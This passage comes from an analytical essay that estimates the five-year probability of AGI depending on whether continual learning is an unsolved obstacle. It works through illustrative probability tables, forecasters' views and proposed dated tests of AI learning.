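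### From the obstacle to a five-year forecast

The inputs in this example are illustrative too. Let o be the probability that the obstacle exists, s the chance that researchers solve it within five years if it does, and g the chance of AGI within five years if nothing is missing or researchers solve the problem in that time. Then

P(AGI within five years) = g × (1 − o × (1 − s))

This example uses 50% for g and 36% for s, the chance Lindy's Law gives for another advance the size of the transformer. If the obstacle is 60% likely to be real, the chance of AGI is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.64), or 31%. If it is 90% likely, the chance is 21%. Lowering s to 5% reduces these results to about 22% and 7%.

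| Chance of solving it in five years (s) | AGI, if the obstacle is 60% likely | AGI, if the obstacle is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 7% |
| 15% | 25% | 12% |
| 36% | 31% | 21% |
| 63% | 39% | 33% |

The 63% in the last row comes from Kokotajlo, who in June 2025 gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. At a constant yearly rate, that is a 63% chance in five years. Patel, the leading advocate of the claim, gives even odds by 2032, which converts to about 39%, much closer to 36% than to 5%. At a 5% chance every five years, reaching even odds would take 68 years. A 5% estimate is easier to defend if several abilities are missing. If there are three, and each has an independent 36% chance of being achieved in five years, the chance of achieving all three is about 5%.

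Which input matters most depends on a forecaster's starting estimates. The next table shows how many percentage points the forecast rises after a ten-point change in each input.

| Starting forecast | Obstacle 10 points less likely | Solution 10 points more likely | AGI 10 points more likely if nothing stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (o = 60%, s = 36%) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 7% (o = 90%, s = 5%) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

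The first forecaster's result depends most on the 50%, although the dispute over continual learning is hardly about that number. She would forecast 15% if it were 25%, and 46% if it were 75%. The second forecaster's result depends almost entirely on whether the obstacle exists and how hard it is to solve. The easier it is to solve, the less its existence matters. Raising o, the probability that it exists, from 60% to 90% lowers the forecast by 14 points when s, the probability of solving it, is 5%, and by 6 points when s is 63%.

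The 50% is probably too high when the solution arrives late. If researchers solve continual learning in the fourth year, developers have only a year left to build AGI with it. Using 25% for cases where researchers have to solve the problem first lowers the 31% to 25% and the 21% to 13%. In June 2025 Patel thought a system that learns continually might become superintelligent quite rapidly, because its copies could pool what they learned in every job. That view supports keeping the 50%. By December he expected gradual progress, with rival companies soon copying the first success, which supports lowering it.

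AI could also speed up the search. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, attributes roughly 80% of that progress to AI. If work on continual learning also went twice as fast, a 36% chance would become 1 − 0.64², or 59%, and the 21% forecast would rise to 32%. The 7% forecast would rise only to 9%. Patel finds it very implausible that AIs that can't learn as a child does could discover how learning works. Kokotajlo answers that they only need to speed up the usual process, by writing the code and helping to analyse experiments. METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks, so it supports Kokotajlo if the remaining work is mostly engineering, but it is much weaker evidence for his view if continual learning requires a new idea.

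### Three tests with dates

The forecast depends on o × (1 − s), the probability that the obstacle exists and nobody solves it within the five years. That probability is 38% for the first forecaster and about 86% for the second, and a good test should change it. People may disagree about whether nightly retraining is a new method or just good use of an old one, and so about whether there was ever an obstacle, but the forecast doesn't depend on the answer.

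The easiest test to run by the end of 2027 would give AI systems and skilled people a new, unpublished set of tasks like those in *Continual Learning Bench*. A system would pass if its gain were at least as large as the people's. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) already has the right kind of control on a larger scale, since it compares agents that do 100 related subtasks in order with agents that do each one separately. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents carry lessons from one machine-learning research task to the next, which would be especially relevant to Kokotajlo's argument.

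Patel's claim needs a longer test. By the end of 2028, employers could give AI systems and newly hired people the same jobs for six months, including one like his video editor's. At the end, they would compare each AI with a fresh copy of the same model, given the company's files and written instructions. Without that comparison, employers could mistake an upgrade to a better model for learning. The systems pass if they improve as much as the people do.

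Byrnes has already described a test that someone could run by the end of 2028. They would train a capable model on data that excludes linear algebra, freeze its weights, give it the textbooks and let it write unlimited notes. The model passes if it solves new problems that go beyond the books. Removing every trace of linear algebra from the data would be difficult, so a field invented after training might work better.

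| Test | Chance of a pass if the obstacle exists and stays unsolved | Chance of a pass otherwise | The 31% forecast after a pass or a fail | The 7% forecast after a pass or a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task sequences, end of 2027 | 30% | 60% | 38% or 24% | 13% or 4% |
| Six months in a job, end of 2028 | 5% | 40% | 46% or 25% | 29% or 5% |
| Textbooks for an unknown field, end of 2028 | 5% | 25% | 44% or 28% | 23% or 6% |

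The chances of passing are illustrative, and each row starts from the original forecasts. The results would be related, so the three updates can't be combined as if they were independent. Failing the textbook test changes little, because retraining could still work where notes don't. The job test would bring the two forecasters closest together. A pass would narrow the gap between them from 24 points to 17, with forecasts of 46% and 29%.

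The table keeps g at 50%. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, only about three of the five years will remain, and both forecasters should lower g regardless of the test results.
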